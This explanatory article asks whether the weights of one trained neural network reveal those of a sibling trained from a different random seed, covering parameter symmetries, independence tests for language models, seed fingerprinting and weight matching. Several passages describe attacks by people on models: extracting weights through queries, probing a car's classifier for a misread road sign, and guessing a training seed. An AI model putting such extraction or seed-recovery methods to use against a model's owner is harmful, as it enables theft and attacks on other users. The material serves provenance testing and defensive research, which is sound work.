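# Whether the weights of one trained neural network reveal those of another trained from a different random start

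## The question and what "reveal" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small image classifier has thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. Training sets their values automatically. A program starts from random values, measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. If an engineer runs the program twice on the same data from different random starts, the two resulting networks usually do the job about equally well, but their weights look unrelated when compared side by side.

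Suppose two networks, run A and run B, are trained by the same process from different random starts. The question is how much someone can learn about B's weights from A's. They might learn nothing, since the random starts were unrelated. They might learn nearly everything, if B is just A with its parts in another order. Or they might learn something in between, if networks from the same training process share a structure that could be used to predict a new network.

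### Networks, seeds and recipes

A network is made of layers of units, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a number of its own (the bias, which counts as a weight here), and passes the total through a simple fixed function called the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

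A network's initialisation is the set of random weights it has before training. The weights have to be random because if every unit in a layer started with the same ones, all the units would compute the same value, receive the same correction, and stay identical throughout training. The layer would then act as a single unit. Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* demonstrates this with 16 hidden units. The largest difference between the corrections for any two units is 0.00 with constant starting weights and 0.16 with random ones. Random starting weights let the units learn different functions, and they also influence which unit learns which function.

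Computers generate random numbers from a seed, a single number that fixes the whole sequence. In a training run, the seed typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The recipe is everything else that defines the run: the architecture (how many layers, how wide, which activation), the data, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the settings. Sibling runs have the same recipe but different seeds.

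*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) took five sizes of an existing language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each size nine more times with new seeds, making ten siblings per size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two of the largest runs, which had become unstable. Individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between siblings settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Models can therefore be equally accurate without computing the same function. These models are small by current standards, and when a model is half guessing, its siblings will guess differently, so stronger siblings may well be more alike.

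The seed also does not account for all of the variation. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) trained copies of a classifier of clothing images, using labels that the classifier supplied. When they fixed the initialisation and the data order, leaving only small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic to cause variation, the copies' agreement with the original on test images peaked at 93.7%. With neither fixed, it was 93.4%. The gap was wider on random noise, at 65.7% against 60.2%. They compared only predicted labels, so the results do not show how far apart the weights were.

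### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(−x + 3)
y = 3h₁ + 5h₂

At x = 1 the hidden units have the values 1 and 2, so y = 3 + 10 = 13. At x = 4 they have the values 7 and 0 (the second sum is −1, which ReLU turns into zero), so y = 21. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, so the network has six weights in total.

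Suppose the two units swap positions, each keeping all its parameters, including its outgoing weights. The output stays the same because it is a sum, and the order of the terms does not matter.

| Version | Unit 1 (in, bias, out) | Unit 2 (in, bias, out) | y at x = 1 | y at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 3 | −1, 3, 5 | 13 | 21 |
| Units swapped | −1, 3, 5 | 2, −1, 3 | 13 | 21 |
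| Unit 1 scaled by 10 | 20, −10, 0.3 | −1, 3, 5 | 13 | 21 |

The original and the swapped version give the same output for every x, but their lists differ in every position. As points in six-dimensional space, the two lists are about 7.6 apart, while the original is 7 away from a network whose weights are all zero. An observer who compared the lists entry by entry would conclude that they were unrelated.

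The table's last row uses a different freedom. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged.

A change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input is a symmetry. Reordering the hidden units of a layer is a permutation, the commonest kind. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, write permutation and scaling as one formula. Let a hidden layer compute h = ReLU(Wx + b) and the next layer z = Vh + c, where W and V are tables of weights and b and c are lists of biases. Choose any permutation matrix P, which reorders the units, and any diagonal matrix D with positive entries, which scales them. Then the weights

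W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

produce the same z. The hidden values become DPh, and V′ exactly undoes the DP.

The number of equivalent versions grows quickly with the width of a layer. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d hidden units has d! orderings and d independent scaling factors. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and for a single layer of 256 units the number of orderings has 507 digits.

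Which symmetries a network has depends on its architecture. Permutation works whenever all the units of a layer share one activation, but positive scaling fails for some popular activations, among them the sigmoid and GELU. The survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogues the common cases. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, attention layers use a query matrix and a key matrix to decide how much each position in a text draws on the others. Only their product matters, which gives a change of basis: for any invertible matrix M,

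(W_Q M)(W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Many language models encode word order by rotating the queries and keys (rotary position embedding), which restricts the choice of M. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor still leaves its attention scores unchanged.

These symmetries account for most of the ways in which two lists of weights can give the same function. Zhao and colleagues report that for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, permutation and positive scaling are the only ways, except in a degenerate case where two units switch on and off at exactly the same inputs. The exceptions come from idle or redundant parts. A ReLU unit that never switches on can have any outgoing weights, and two identical units can divide their outgoing weights between them in any proportion. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls these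 cases "accidental symmetries". Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

Because of these symmetries, two networks can compute the same function even when their weights look unrelated. The symmetries don't make sibling runs compute the same function, though, and the agreement figures above indicate that siblings usually don't. So reordering and rescaling A will not, in general, turn it exactly into B, and only experiments can show how close it can come.

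### What an observer may want, and what they may hold

"Reveal" can mean that the observer recovers B's exact weights, in the order B's owner stores them. It can mean that the observer recovers B's weights up to symmetry, by finding any list of weights equivalent to B's. Or it can mean that the observer obtains a network that behaves like B, whatever its weights are.

Recovering B's exact weights is the most demanding goal, and for a ReLU network it is impossible from B's answers alone. The swapped and scaled versions of the two-unit network respond identically to every input, so an observer could never work out which one the owner has by querying it. Jagielski and colleagues call the goal a strawman for this reason. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, because all the versions compute the same function. It matters when an observer already has some of B's weights and needs the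 rest to fit them. A recovered layer with its units in a different order won't work with a stolen layer until someone matches the units.

Researchers who reconstruct weights from a network's answers therefore aim for recovery up to symmetry. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) defines the goal as finding the parameters as precisely as possible "up to transformations that preserve its observable behavior". Which transformations qualify depends on what the observer can see. If the observer sees only which label B chooses, and not the scores behind the choice, then doubling all the scores changes nothing visible, and the set of networks that the observer cannot tell apart is larger.

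A network can also behave like B to different degrees. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a copy's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same label as B, even when B is wrong, from its task accuracy, the share it labels correctly. Sibling runs tend to be about equally accurate, so an observer who has A probably already has a network about as good as B. Fidelity is more interesting, because an attacker who wants to exploit B's particular mistakes needs a copy that makes them too. Similarly, for language models, *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's functionality from recovering its components, such as weights or details of the architecture.

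The answer also depends on what the observer starts with. They may know the recipe, or have all of A, part of B (such as a few layers copied from a server), or the right to query B as a customer. The table sets these starting points against the three goals.

| The observer holds | B's exact numbers | B's numbers up to symmetry | A network that behaves like B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe | Needs B's seed too, and hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly | Only if sibling runs arrive at the same function | A new sibling run, at the full cost of training |
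| All of A | Needs B's ordering and scaling as well as its function | To the extent that B is A rearranged | A itself, to the extent that siblings agree |
| Fragments of B | The fragments themselves; the gaps remain | Depends on whether another copy can fill the gaps | Depends on whether the patched network works |
| The right to query B | Out of reach from answers alone, for ReLU networks | The most that answers can give | A network trained on B's answers |

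Observers often hold several of these at once. Someone who reconstructs a network through queries usually knows at least its architecture, and may know that it descends from a public model. How much each query reveals also varies, because some services return only a label and others return every score. An observer who has the recipe and can afford enough computing power can train their own version of A, and then another. A thief who has copied A may not know what data it was trained on. An observer with both A and B in full has nothing left to recover, but can still ask whether the two had separate random starts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) addresses that problem.

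This question matters in practice when a provider gives each user or server a different set of weights. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, describe a seller whose image classifier runs in many people's cars. A malicious buyer can probe the copy in their own car, perhaps 10,000 times, until they find an altered road sign that it misreads, and then leave the sign where another owner will drive past. The attack always carries over if the cars share the same weights. It may not if each car has its own, though Zhang and colleagues found that retraining with different randomness helps only to a degree and without any guarantee. Oesch and colleagues consider the same idea for fleets of small devices, but warn that "different weights do not guarantee different weaknesses". Other designs, such as *Unextractable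 Protocol Models* (2026), keep changing a single model's weights so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. In each case, the protection depends on one copy revealing little about the next. For the car seller, this means that the copies must make different mistakes, whereas an operator worried about a thief who collects a model piece by piece needs the weights not to fit together, and can use copies that behave identically.

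## The first view: separate runs are independent

Suppose the car seller trains a separate classifier for each car from a different random start, and a thief copies the weights from one car. According to the first view, if the thief already knew how the seller trains the classifiers, they learn nothing new about the weights in the next car.

### The argument

Hold everything about a training run fixed except the initial weights: the data, the order of the examples, the optimiser, the settings, and any random choices along the way. Training is then a mathematical function F that turns starting weights into trained weights. If run A starts from a₀ and run B from b₀, the results are

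A = F(a₀) and B = F(b₀).

If the seller draws a₀ and b₀ independently, A and B are independent too. Applying a function to each of two independent random quantities cannot make them dependent, however complicated the function is. This also holds if the two runs use different data orders, since that only replaces F with two fixed functions. Seeing A should therefore not change the probability that an observer who knows the recipe gives to any possible B.

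The condition "who knows the recipe" matters because an observer without the recipe may work out from A what data and settings the seller used, and so learn about B. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how a die is loaded can use one throw to predict the next a little better, even though the throws are independent. A provides information about B only through what it reveals about the recipe R. It therefore contains no more information about B than about R, or I(A; B) ≤ I(A; R) in the notation of information theory.

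Runs can be independent in the formal sense and still end with the same weights. Fitting a straight line to points by least squares normally has one best answer, so training reaches the same slope and intercept from any start. Knowing A adds nothing in this case because the recipe already determines B. If some filters in an image classifier came out nearly the same in every run, that similarity would likewise come from the recipe and would not be evidence against independence.

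The argument also leaves out the cost of training. Someone may know the full recipe but be unable to afford a single run. The recipe fixes the probability of every possible B, but this observer cannot compute those probabilities. By stealing A, they get a sample of what the recipe produces without paying for a run. How much they can learn about B from that sample depends on how much the recipe's networks have in common, which the argument leaves open.

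### A test that needs no retraining

To check whether two released models are independent, it helps to know how similar unrelated models are, but training a thousand large models to find out would be too expensive. *Independence Tests for Language Models* uses the permutation symmetry to avoid this training. The method depends on two conditions.

The initialisation has to be invariant, meaning that shuffling the hidden units of a random start gives another start that is exactly as probable. Standard initialisations meet this condition because they draw the weights of every unit in a layer from the same distribution.

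Training has to be equivariant: shuffling the units and then training must give the same result as training and then shuffling. For a permutation π,

F(π(a₀)) = π(F(a₀)).

Common optimisers such as gradient descent and Adam satisfy this condition because the correction to a unit depends on its weights and the signals passing through it, not on its position in the list. A rule that gave unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2 would break the condition. So would a fixed schedule of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, because the schedule refers to units by position. The paper extends its proof to dropout by treating the schedule as random, and notes that developers of language models have mostly stopped using dropout.

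Together, the conditions mean that a shuffled copy of A is exactly what the run would have produced from a shuffled start, and that start was as probable as the real one. A tester can therefore make as many stand-ins for A as they like without training anything. The test then has three steps:

1. Choose a similarity score, such as the distance between the two sets of weights with its sign reversed, and compute it for A and B.
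2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and compute the score again, still against the unchanged B. Repeat this 99 times.
3. Rank the real score among all 100. The p-value is the share of the scores that are at least as high as the real one, with ties broken at random.

If A and B are independent, the real A is one of 100 equally probable versions, and B has no special relation to any of them. The real score is equally likely to take any rank, so a p-value of 0.01 occurs exactly one time in a hundred. This requires no assumption about either model's data or how B's developer trained it. If B descends from A, unit 17 of B still resembles unit 17 of A. Shuffling A's units destroys this resemblance, so the real score ranks highest.

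With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit of A with a unit of B so that the paired units' incoming weights are as similar as possible. It then measures whether the paired units tend to share a position. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random permutation, so a standard formula gives the p-value. The tester can then combine the results from all the layers.

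But the test can miss close relationships between models, because it detects only whether the positions of A's units are related to the positions of B's. If someone copies A and shuffles the copy's units, the copy passes as independent. So does a model trained from a new start to imitate A's outputs, because those outputs don't depend on the order of A's units. *Independence Tests for Language Models* counts the imitator as independent by definition, although it contains information about A.

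The paper's second test still works on copies whose hidden units have been shuffled. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, called the gate and the up-projection, and has separate incoming weights for each. The test pairs the units of A and B by their gate signals, pairs them again by their up-projection signals, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling B changes both pairings in the same way, so any agreement remains. There is no proof that this test's output is an exact p-value.

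### What the tests found

*Independence Tests for Language Models* applied these tests to 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. Of the 210 pairs of models, 69 share an ancestor and 141 do not. The first test identified all 69 related pairs. For the other 141, its p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts. For example, Llama 2 and the original Llama had a p-value of 0.98 with the distance between weights and 0.60 with the faster version. The second test's outputs for the 141 pairs were also spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so in practice they behave like p-values.

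These 141 pairs provide less evidence than they appear to. The 21 models descend from six base models, so the pairs represent only fifteen distinct pairs of random starts. The base models also come from different developers, who used different data, so they are not sibling runs.

A smaller experiment in the same paper did use siblings. The researchers trained two 7-billion-weight models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the initialisation and the data order, and tested them at four points in training. The table gives the p-values by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed.

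| Tokens | Distance between weights | Pairing by weights | Pairing by signals | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.93 | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.64 | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

No value in the table is below 0.01. The last column is the most informative because the second test would have detected a sibling that was just the other network with its units reordered, and probably a much weaker resemblance too. In a layer with 11,008 units, the rank correlation between two unrelated pairings is typically within about 0.01 of zero, so the correlation would stand out if even one unit in twenty had a counterpart that both pairings found.

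Still, the second test's output fell at every checkpoint. Four random numbers come out in descending order one time in 24, so this may well be chance. It could also mean that the siblings' units had slowly begun to correspond. The experiment stopped too early to tell, at 18 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the roughly 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2.

### How much the order of the units could explain

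The first test examines only the order of the units, so it helps to know how large a part of the weights that is. In Llama-7B, each of the layers in question has 11,008 hidden units, which can stand in 11,008! different orders. Writing down one of them takes

log₂(11,008!) ≈ 132,000 bits,

or about 16 kilobytes. The layer itself consists of three tables of 4,096 × 11,008 weights. At 16 bits per weight, they take up

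3 × 4,096 × 11,008 × 16 ≈ 2.2 billion bits,

or about 270 megabytes. The order therefore accounts for about one part in 16,000 of the layer's storage. For all 32 such layers in the model, the orders would fit in about half a megabyte, while the weights fill more than eight gigabytes.

Storage is only an upper limit on how much siblings can differ, since trained weights are far from arbitrary. But the gap shows how much depends on whether siblings are the same network rearranged. If they were exact rearrangements, then setting aside the other symmetries, a thief with A would be missing only 132,000 bits per layer of B. If they are not, working out the order leaves nearly everything about B still to find. An even spread of p-values on the first test is compatible with either case, because it shows only that the orders are unrelated.

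### Comparing weights across seeds

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, separated the effect of the seed from that of the data. They trained four language models of 291 million weights, using two seeds on each of two datasets, general web text and mathematical text. Then they compared the models' embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each token.

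Their method finds the rotation that best carries one table onto the other, and then the reordering of the columns that comes closest to that rotation. The overlap c between the two would be n, the number of columns, if one table were an exact reordering of the other. For unrelated tables, the p-value is at most about

n! · exp(−c²/2),

where the factor n! makes up for having picked the best of n! reorderings. With 896 columns, c has to exceed about 102 before this bound drops below 1.

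Models with the same seed matched clearly, even when one had learned from web text and the other from mathematics, while models with different seeds showed no significant match, even when they had learned from the same text. The seed affected the arrangement of the weights more than the data did. Zhang and Goldstein explain this through the symmetries. Moving the weights along a continuous symmetry, such as a rotation, doesn't change the error, so training doesn't push them in that direction, and their position along it stays as initialised. This explanation is exact only for idealised training with certain optimisers, and approximate for Adam and its variants, which most developers use.

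The lack of a match between seeds rules out a shared order of columns, but not a shared geometry. If B's embedding table were A's after an arbitrary rotation, the best rotation would fit perfectly, but it would not look like any reordering, so the p-value would stay high. Zhang and Goldstein also saw block-like patterns in the attention layers of models with different seeds, and suggest that training on the same data may produce similar attention features.

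A cruder measure is the cosine similarity between two models' weights, with each model's weights taken as one long list. It is 1 for lists that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated random ones. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports it for small language models with different seeds. Both models were trained on the same web text, and one was then trained further on children's stories or computer code. The similarity was between 0.30 and 0.33, which is surprisingly high for independent runs.

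The likely explanation is mundane. Language models contain scaling factors, called gains, that usually start at exactly 1 in every run, while most other weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.02. A model with 12 blocks and a width of 768 has 25 × 768 = 19,200 gains, whose squares add up to 19,200. If it has around 120 million other weights, their squares add up to about 48,000. Two untrained models would then have a cosine similarity of

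19,200 / (19,200 + 48,000) ≈ 0.29

before either had seen any data. Anyone who has read the code knows the starting value of the gains, so this similarity reveals nothing about a particular run.

Tong and colleagues also measured similarity using combinations of weights designed to stay the same when a network's units are reordered. Models from different seeds scored only 0.01 to 0.04, while a model and its descendant scored 0.996 even after the extra training on children's stories. If a model from another seed were the original with its units reordered, it should have scored about as high as the descendant. This is direct evidence that, at least in these small models, separate runs are not exact rearrangements of each other.

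Siblings do share the overall size of the weights in each layer. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found that networks trained with the same settings but different seeds finish with nearly equal variance in each layer. They picture a layer's weights as a point on a sphere around zero, with siblings on spheres of almost the same radius. A thief who has A can therefore estimate B's radius in every layer. But the radius is one number for a layer that may have 135 million weights, and two random points on such a sphere are almost certain to be nearly at right angles to each other. The radius also depends on the training settings, so an observer could estimate it from any run that used the same ones.

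Two runs can end in different places even when they start in nearly the same place. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both with the same data order and other random choices. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies diverge and end up separated by a loss barrier, meaning the error rises on the straight line between their weights. The same change had much less effect later in training.

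This result is compatible with the finding that models with the same seed still match after training on different data, because two networks can settle into separate low-error regions while most of their units keep their original places in the list.

### Guessing the seed

The independence argument assumes that the two starts are truly random, but in practice each is generated from a short seed. If a 32-bit seed sets both the start and the data order, a recipe can produce only about 4.3 billion different siblings. Someone who knows the recipe then has at most 32 bits of uncertainty about B, whereas a single layer of Llama-7B takes up 2.2 billion bits. In principle, an attacker could try every seed.

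Guessing the seed is difficult because testing each guess takes a full training run. Researchers tend to choose memorable seeds, which shortens the list of seeds to try. Tong and colleagues used 42, 123, 1000 and 2000, and Zhang and Goldstein used 2 and 3. But even with the right seed, the attacker must repeat the arithmetic exactly to get the same weights, as Jagielski and colleagues found with their clothing classifier. The single-weight experiment of Kwok and colleagues suggests that this is because tiny differences early in a run can grow into different solutions.

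Recent work has reduced the computation needed for part of this attack, because it allows someone to check a guess without training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that untrained language models already rank some tokens first far more often than others. They fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and recorded which token it ranked most likely to come next. With seed 42 and sequences of 1,024 tokens, the most common top-ranked token came first 6.35% of the time. With seed 43, a different token came first 10.2% of the time. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased model would rank each one first about 0.002% of the time.

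The bias comes from the architecture. The activation functions in these models treat positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the internal signals for all inputs slightly towards a common direction. The attention layers then average the signals over many positions, so the differences between inputs largely cancel while the common direction remains. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues show that after one ordinary layer and one averaging step, the expected cosine similarity between the signals for two unrelated sequences of length T is

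T / (T + π − 1),

where π is the usual constant 3.14. For T = 128 this gives 0.98, up from about 0.31 before the averaging. The random weights determine the direction, so each seed favours its own tokens.

Training hides these preferences but doesn't remove them completely. Tong and colleagues' test relies on what remains. They feed the same random inputs to an untrained network and a trained one, and pick the outputs that both score lowest on average. For each output, they check whether the two networks' scores rise and fall together across inputs. In an initial measurement of this kind, the correlation between a trained model and its own starting point was only about 0.006, but it stayed above chance over 10,000 inputs.

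Four models with the Llama design, trained on about 10 billion tokens, matched their own initialisations with p-values below 0.01, and so did four with the design of Qwen, another language model family. None matched the initialisation of a different seed, though they had seen the same data in the same order. When Tong and colleagues used the networks' internal signals, the p-values for all eight mismatched pairs were below 0.5 on both of their statistical tests, which is slightly odd. Either their baseline for chance is a little too low, or there is a faint similarity that doesn't depend on the seed.

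An attacker could use the test to search for a seed by generating the untrained network for each candidate and comparing it with B. Checking a seed this way takes much less computation than a training run, but at a threshold of 0.01, a search through 4.3 billion seeds would produce about 43 million false matches. The attacker could single out the right seed only if its p-value were below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The four Qwen-style models reached that level when the test used their internal signals. The four Llama-style models did not, and no model came close when the test used only output scores.

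Only someone who already has B's weights can see its internal signals. A customer who can see B's output scores might be able to pick the right seed from a few dozen likely ones, but would then have to repeat the training run exactly. More inputs might make the test more reliable, while the much longer training of commercial models might make it less so. The seller can prevent the attack by drawing a long random seed, such as one of 128 bits, and keeping it secret.

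Seeds also affect the text that a model writes. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, showed that a text can be traced to the model that wrote it even when all the candidate models trained on exactly the same data, and that a difference in random seed can be enough to tell them apart. Identifying a model this way doesn't recover its seed.

If the seller drew the two seeds independently, none of these methods can use A to identify B, because A's fingerprint points only to A's own start. But if the seller uses 1, 2, 3 and so on as seeds, an attacker who identifies one can guess the rest.

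### Runs that share a seed by accident

The argument fails if two supposedly separate runs start from the same weights. This could easily happen by accident if two teams run a published training script without changing the seed written into it. The same-seed models of Zhang and Goldstein show that the two networks would keep a matching arrangement even if the teams used different data. A seller who trained every copy with such a script, changing only the data order, would lose much of the protection against a thief who combines pieces of different copies.

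*Independence Tests for Language Models* found no sign of accidentally shared random starts among its six base models, although six is a small sample. The first test is well suited to detecting a shared start, which leaves the units in the same positions. A seller could run the test on every pair of copies before sending them out.

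## The second view: the runs are one solution rearranged

According to the second view, separate training runs arrive at the same solution and differ mainly in the order of their hidden units. The random start determines which unit computes which feature, but the features are much the same in every run. If this view is right, a thief who copies the network in one car also has the separately trained network in another, except for the order of its hidden units.

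The small language models that Tong and colleagues compared were not exact rearrangements of each other. It is still unknown whether networks trained from different random starts are approximate rearrangements of each other, and how much an observer could learn about one network's weights from another's if they are.

### The conjecture

Most research on this question looks at what happens between two networks. For any λ between 0 and 1, the list λA + (1 − λ)B mixes the two sets of weights position by position, and the result is itself a network that can classify images or predict text. If L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, then the loss barrier between A and B is

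max over λ of { L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1 − λ)L(B)] }.

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be at a given point between the two networks, such as halfway or a third of the way, if it changed at a constant rate from one to the other. The barrier is the most that the actual loss exceeds this value. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. The gap is usually largest near the middle, so many experiments just average the two networks' weights.

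Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. The two-unit network described earlier has units (2, −1, 3) and (−1, 3, 5), each listed as incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight. Averaging this network with a copy whose units are swapped gives two identical units, (0.5, 1, 4). At x = −2 the network and its copy both output 25, but the average outputs 0. Undoing the swap before averaging removes the barrier.

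In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that most solutions training finds from different random starts belong to a set of networks whose units can be reordered so that no barrier lies between any two of them. The formal version applies only to networks above some width and allows a small chance that a run falls outside the set. It leaves out the scaling symmetry because training tends to balance the weights on either side of a unit.

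A network's neurons can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, so the first evidence was indirect. Entezari and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network. The two kinds of barrier were similar across many architectures and datasets.

This comparison is weaker for deep networks than it looks. Without reordering, the barrier was 0.90 for the image classifier VGG16 on a dataset with ten classes, and 0.99 for another image classifier, ResNet18, on a dataset with a hundred. These are roughly the error rates of random guessing, so the averaged networks no longer worked. Averaging any two incompatible networks would give the same figures, whether or not one is a rearrangement of the other.

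### Pairing units by their signals

Researchers tried to pair units across runs well before the conjecture. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different random starts on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. All four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. Li and colleagues ran the same images through each network and calculated how strongly each unit's signal in one network correlated with each unit's signal in another.

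They then paired the units in two ways. The looser method paired each unit in the first network with its best match in the second, even if that match was already paired with another unit. The stricter method gave every unit its own partner.

Many units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network. In the first layer, the looser pairing gave correlations from almost 1 down to about 0.3, and units at the bottom of that range had no close equivalent. The match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Pairing units by mutual information, which also picks up relationships that correlation misses, gave much the same pairs.

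The stricter pairing sometimes produced far worse matches. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units that respond to faces and the other has five, one of the six has to pair with an almost unrelated unit. They also found groups of units that covered the same small space of signals in both networks, although the individual units within the groups differed. Reordering cannot remove this difference, because it moves whole units without mixing them.

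Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for such groups by a stricter criterion, that the signals of the units in one network span the same space as those in the other. They found less similarity in convolutional layers than researchers had generally expected. The early work thus suggests that the networks share a core but are less similar overall than the second view requires.

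### Weight matching

The conjecture became much easier to test with a method called weight matching. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, designed it to need no data, only the two lists of weights. It looks for the order of B's units that brings B closest to A. If π(B) is B after reordering, then

‖A − π(B)‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2A·π(B),

where ‖A‖ is the length of A's list as a vector. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's list, so the closest order is the one that makes the dot product A·π(B) largest. The method proceeds as follows:

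1. Start with B's units in the order in which its owner stores them.
2. Pick a hidden layer and build a similarity table. The entry for unit i of A and unit j of B is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Choose one entry from every row and every column so that the total is as large as possible, and reorder B's units to match. This is called a linear assignment problem, and fast exact methods for it exist.
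4. Do the same for another hidden layer, and keep going through the layers until no order changes.

The method has to revisit the layers because they affect each other. Reordering the units of one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of every unit in the next. In matrix form, the similarity table for layer ℓ is

W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ,

where P_{ℓ−1} and P_{ℓ+1} are the orders currently chosen for the neighbouring layers of B.

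Take two networks with two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases. Each unit has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. In network A the units are (3, 0, 1), (2, 2, 1) and (0, −1, 2). In network B they are (0, −1, 3), (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0). The similarity table is:

| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 | B's unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| A's unit 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
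| A's unit 3 | 7 | 1 | −2 |

A's first and second units both resemble B's second unit most, but only one of them can be paired with it. The best of the six possible pairings matches A's first unit with B's second, A's second with B's third, and A's third with B's first. Its total is 10 + 6 + 7 = 23, compared with 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 for the stored order. This pairing reduces the distance between the networks from √30 ≈ 5.5 to √4 = 2.

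With one hidden layer, a single pass finds the best order. With more layers, finding the best combination of orders is NP-hard, so the method stops when reordering any single layer no longer improves the result. On real networks, the method takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

Every entry in the similarity table depends on B's weights. Someone who holds both networks can therefore use weight matching to measure how alike they are, but cannot use it to produce B from A. The method still matters to a thief who has only A, because it measures how closely siblings' weights agree when differences in their order are ignored.

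### Where reordering removes the barrier

Results depend heavily on how wide the networks are. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between fully connected networks, in which every unit receives signals from all the units in the layer before. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they could not remove it for either of the two image classifiers they tried at their usual widths. ResNet-20 had to be 32 times wider than usual before the barrier disappeared. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67% but did not remove it.

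Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, got similar results by pairing units according to their signals. For fully connected networks, the barrier vanished once the layers were wide enough. For convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, a notable barrier remained in most settings, even with wide networks. It grew when the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, was almost high enough to make training unstable. Benzing and colleagues think such runs find truly different solutions.

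Their title refers to a more surprising result. They trained two fully connected networks, worked out which units corresponded, and used that pairing to reorder the networks' original random weights. The average of the two reordered starts classified images significantly better than chance, although neither had been trained. The random start seems to determine which unit has which role in these networks, as the second view supposes. The same experiment with convolutional networks gave results barely above chance.

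*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Zhan, Li and Wu, studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. As the learning networks get wider, the barrier that remains after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

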